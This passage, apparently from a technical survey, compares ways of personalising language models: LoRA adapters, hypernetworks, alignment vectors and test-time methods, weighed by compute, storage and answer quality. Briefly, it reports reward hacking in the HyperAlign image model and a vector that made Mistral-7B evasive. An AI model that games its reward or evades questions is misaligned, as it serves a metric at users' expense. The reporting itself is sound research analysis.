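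*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) moves this step to the user's own device. The device generates the adapter once, or occasionally, stores it, and attaches it to the model for every query. The last part of this hypernetwork squeezes the user's representation into a short list of coefficients and then expands it into A or B. The paper suggests reading the expansion as a mixture of learned "principal" matrices:

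adapter for user u ≈ c₁(u)M₁ + c₂(u)M₂ + …

Like PReF's base rewards, the mixture probably can't represent a preference that nobody in the training data had. A detail missing from the profile also can't affect the adapter.

The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes Per-Pcs, a method that builds an adapter for one user from pieces of trained adapters that other users contribute.

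### Storing, switching and updating

A service can use an adapter in two ways. It can merge BA into W, which adds no computation at all but produces a model for one user only. To serve many people from one copy, it keeps the adapter separate and computes

Wx + sB(Ax)

for each input x. The graphics card can process Wx for a whole batch of users together and then add each person's own correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the correction takes 0.4% more arithmetic at rank 8 and 3% more at rank 64. The real slowdown is likely to be larger, because many small multiplications use a graphics card inefficiently.

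An adapter's size matters more than the computation it adds. OPPU's rank-64 adapter takes 671 megabytes at four bytes per number, about 40 times as much as the 17-megabyte adapter in the StyleVector comparison, so storing one for each of a million users would take 671 terabytes. An 80-gigabyte GPU with 30 gigabytes set aside for adapters could hold about 1,760 of the small ones or 44 of the large ones. The system has to fetch any others when their users send requests. At 25 gigabytes per second, a realistic rate for transfers from main memory, fetching takes less than a millisecond for a small adapter and 27 milliseconds for a large one. Users wouldn't notice either delay, but on a busy server, transfers of large adapters could compete with other work.

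Adapters also interfere with caching. An adapter changes the internal states that a service saves for its standard instructions, so the service must save a separate set for each user.

Most of the recurring work is updating the adapters. Zhang and He measured 59 milliseconds per training sample for a 4-billion-parameter model, so one pass over 1,000 samples takes about a minute. Doing this for a million users would take 16,400 hours on an H100 card. An adapter also works only with the weights it was trained with, so replacing the base model usually means retraining every adapter, while a preference text works with the new model immediately.

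### Alignment vectors

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, describe a method that falls between training and test-time adaptation. They fine-tune all of a model's weights on a preference and subtract the original weights from the result. The difference is the alignment vector. To use it, they add a multiple back:

θ = θ_original + λ(θ_aligned − θ_original).

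Setting λ = 0 gives the original model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Changing λ afterwards requires no further training, but it changes the weights, so the model isn't frozen in the sense used so far.

Shahriar and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to prefer expert answers to generic ones, and generic answers to evasive ones, in medicine, finance and law. They then made λ negative to reverse the preference. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and the table shows how often Mistral-7B gave the requested type.

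| Field | Evasive, by prompt | Evasive, by vector | Generic, by prompt | Generic, by vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 30% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Finance | 20% | 85% | 25% | 50% |
| Law | 45% | 95% | 35% | 65% |

The vector was much better than the prompt at making the model evasive. The middle setting worked less well. In medicine, 40% of the answers meant to be generic were evasive, so λ partly controls how often the model evades the question, not just how expert it sounds. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests perhaps 20 answers per setting.

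The method needs less training when there are several preferences. Covering every combination of three fields with three levels each would take 27 joint training runs, whereas three vectors can be mixed in any proportion. Shahriar and colleagues also report that a vector still works at other fine-tuning stages of the same model. But the vector is as large as the model, and each value of λ gives a different full set of weights, about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters, so two users with different settings can't share a copy. If the developer trained a low-rank adapter instead, λ would be the factor s, and the service could set it separately for each request.

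### When training pays for itself

Training an adapter for a user takes less total compute than a test-time method after S/(t − a) answers. Here S is the compute used for training minus any used to set up the test-time method, t is the compute per answer with the test-time method, and a is the compute per answer with the trained model. If t is no larger than a, training never saves compute. Each retraining restarts the count, so the threshold applies to the number of answers between updates.

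Li and colleagues, who proposed TPO's loop of written criticism and revision, estimate that TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query (one PFLOP here is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) and that DPO training of their 70-billion-parameter model takes 72,840 PFLOPs. They describe TPO's computation as less than 0.01% of that used for training, but the ratio is 0.013%, and it compares a single query with a whole training run. The training run takes as much computation as about 7,800 TPO queries, the figure mentioned earlier.

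That figure leaves out the compute needed to answer with the trained model. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so processing 4,096 tokens with 70 billion weights takes about 0.57 PFLOPs. Subtracting this from 9.3 PFLOPs raises the break-even point to about 8,300 queries.

A large service would reach that number very quickly for a preference that all its users share. One user would take years to reach it, but no user would supply the 64,000 preference pairs in that training run. The run used about 1.14 PFLOPs per pair, so training on 100 of one person's pairs at the same rate would use 114 PFLOPs, as much as 12 TPO queries. An adapter should need somewhat less because it doesn't require gradients for the frozen weights.

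*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) covers models that turn noise into an image over many steps. Its hypernetwork generates low-rank adapters from the prompt and the unfinished image, instead of calculating a reward gradient at each step, as some test-time methods do. For 1,000 prompts, the paper reports totals of 66 hours for the test-time method FreeDoM, 83 hours for another, DyMO, and 8.83 hours for HyperAlign, including 8 hours of training.

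These totals seem to mix two image models. The paper gives all three for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but FreeDoM takes 120 seconds per image on that model, which would add up to 33 hours. The 66 hours match FreeDoM's 240 seconds per image on FLUX, a larger model.

| Image model | FreeDoM, 1,000 images | HyperAlign, 1,000 images | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33 hours | 8.8 hours | 246 images |
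| FLUX | 67 hours | 16.4 hours | 193 images |

HyperAlign is therefore about four times as fast over 1,000 images, not seven and a half times. These times are for its fastest version, which generates an adapter once per image. Generating a new adapter at every step raises the time on Stable Diffusion from 3 seconds to 5.

HyperAlign's images scored higher than FreeDoM's on nearly every automatic measure, and participants in a 100-person study preferred its FLUX images to those of DyMO and three trained models. Reward hacking was still a danger. When Xie and colleagues trained on the reward alone, without a penalty that keeps the model close to images people had liked, the reward rose from 0.296 to 0.313, but the prompt-matching score fell from 0.285 to 0.250, below the unmodified model's 0.275. HyperAlign serves one general reward, so the compute used to train it is spread over all users.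 The same would be true of a hypernetwork that generates personal adapters.

On headlines, Zhang and He measured 19 milliseconds of training per sample for the personal reward model used in best-of-N, compared with 59 for a personal adapter. One pass over 1,000 samples would take 19 seconds for the reward model and 59 for the adapter. Each answer takes about 1.5 seconds to generate, and scoring adds almost no time.

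| Answers per query | Best-of-N, seconds | Saved by the adapter, seconds | Adapter cheaper from query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 3 |
| 30 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 1 |

This assumes that the system generates answers one after another, that both models train on the same number of samples, and that the reward model's training data takes no time to create. Generating in batches favours best-of-N. If a batch of five took 1.8 seconds instead of 7.5, the adapter would save only 0.3 seconds per query and would need nearly 130 queries to catch up.

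The other two assumptions also favour best-of-N. An adapter can learn from texts the user has already written, but this reward model learns from scored candidates that the language model must first generate. Zhang and He used up to 3,000 candidates per user and up to 15 training passes. At the rates above, generating 3,000 candidates would take 75 minutes and training for 15 passes another 14. With that time included, the adapter takes less time from the start.

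An adapter saves much less computation per answer when the alternative is putting examples in the prompt, because the model avoids reading only about 2,000 tokens. The users in the OPPU title task had about 443 past papers of 182 tokens each, or 80,600 tokens. Training on a token takes about three times the computation of reading it, so one training pass takes as much computation as reading 242,000 tokens. The adapter saves that much after about 120 answers, or about 360 if training takes three passes. This assumes that the adapter replaces the examples, but Tan and colleagues usually got their best results with both.

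### Which gives better answers

Comparing the two methods' resource use is useful only if their answers are similarly good. Zhang and He found that five to ten answers were enough for best-of-N to beat the adapter on three of five tasks, but their test favours best-of-N. The reward model for best-of-N was trained to predict ROUGE, the evaluation measure, while the adapter was trained only to imitate the user's texts.

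Adapters can also be combined with test-time selection. For headlines, Zhang and He generated candidates with an adapted model and picked the best with the same reward model. The adapted model's single answers were already much better than the unadapted model's, and selection improved them further, though by less than it improved the unadapted model's answers. They suggest the reward model had trouble because it was trained on a different model's headlines. Retraining it on the adapted model's output might recover some of the gain, but would require generating thousands more candidates.

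For general preferences, fine-tuning does not consistently beat methods that leave the model frozen. GenARM's answers did about as well as those of a model trained with DPO, while PALC's did worse. None of these experiments had the users themselves choose between answers from an adapted model and a frozen one.

### Short histories and changing tastes

As well as the most active users, Tan and colleagues tested groups of 20 users at different activity levels, on movie tags and tweets. An adapter with retrieved examples was ahead at every level, and its lead grew with the length of the history. A large adapter trained on few texts can memorise them instead of learning a style. In the PLUME experiments, abstracts were best when the personal adapter had rank 4, and titles needed only rank 1. Higher ranks made both slightly worse. For a new user, a preference text, PReF's ten to twenty comparisons,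 or a hypernetwork that needs only a profile works better.

To imitate a change in behaviour, Tan and colleagues limited each user's history to the 100 items least similar to the new question. The adapter was more robust than retrieval on titles, but not on tweets. On titles, the ROUGE-1 score with one retrieved example fell from 0.505 to 0.475, no better than without personalisation, while the adapter's fell from 0.519 to 0.493. On tweets, one unrelated example still scored 0.543, while the adapter scored 0.528, the same as the unpersonalised model.

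This test changes the subject but keeps the user's taste the same. If the mortgage reader chooses three-sentence answers for two years and then wants long ones, an adapter trained on the whole history will keep producing short answers until the new choices outweigh the old. An instruction in the prompt takes effect with the next answer. Tan and colleagues list conflicting and changing interests among OPPU's limitations. A developer could drop old data or give it less weight, but would have to estimate how fast tastes change.

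### Forgetting and undoing

Fine-tuning on narrow data can damage abilities the data doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training an adapter doesn't change the model's original weights, and Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which small trained modules resisted forgetting. But the model may still perform worse on other tasks while the adapter is attached. OPPU's tests can't rule this out because each adapter was tested only on the task it was trained for. A service could reduce the risk by attaching the adapter only for requests similar to that task.

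Detaching an adapter restores the original model exactly, which is an advantage over retraining all the weights. Removing the effect of a single training text is harder, because nobody can isolate it among the adapter's millions of numbers. If a user regrets including a text, the system has to train a new adapter on the remaining ones. That takes about a minute at Zhang and He's rates, but only if the service has kept the texts, which a user worried about privacy may not want. With a preference text or a stored example, the user can read the unwanted line and delete it.
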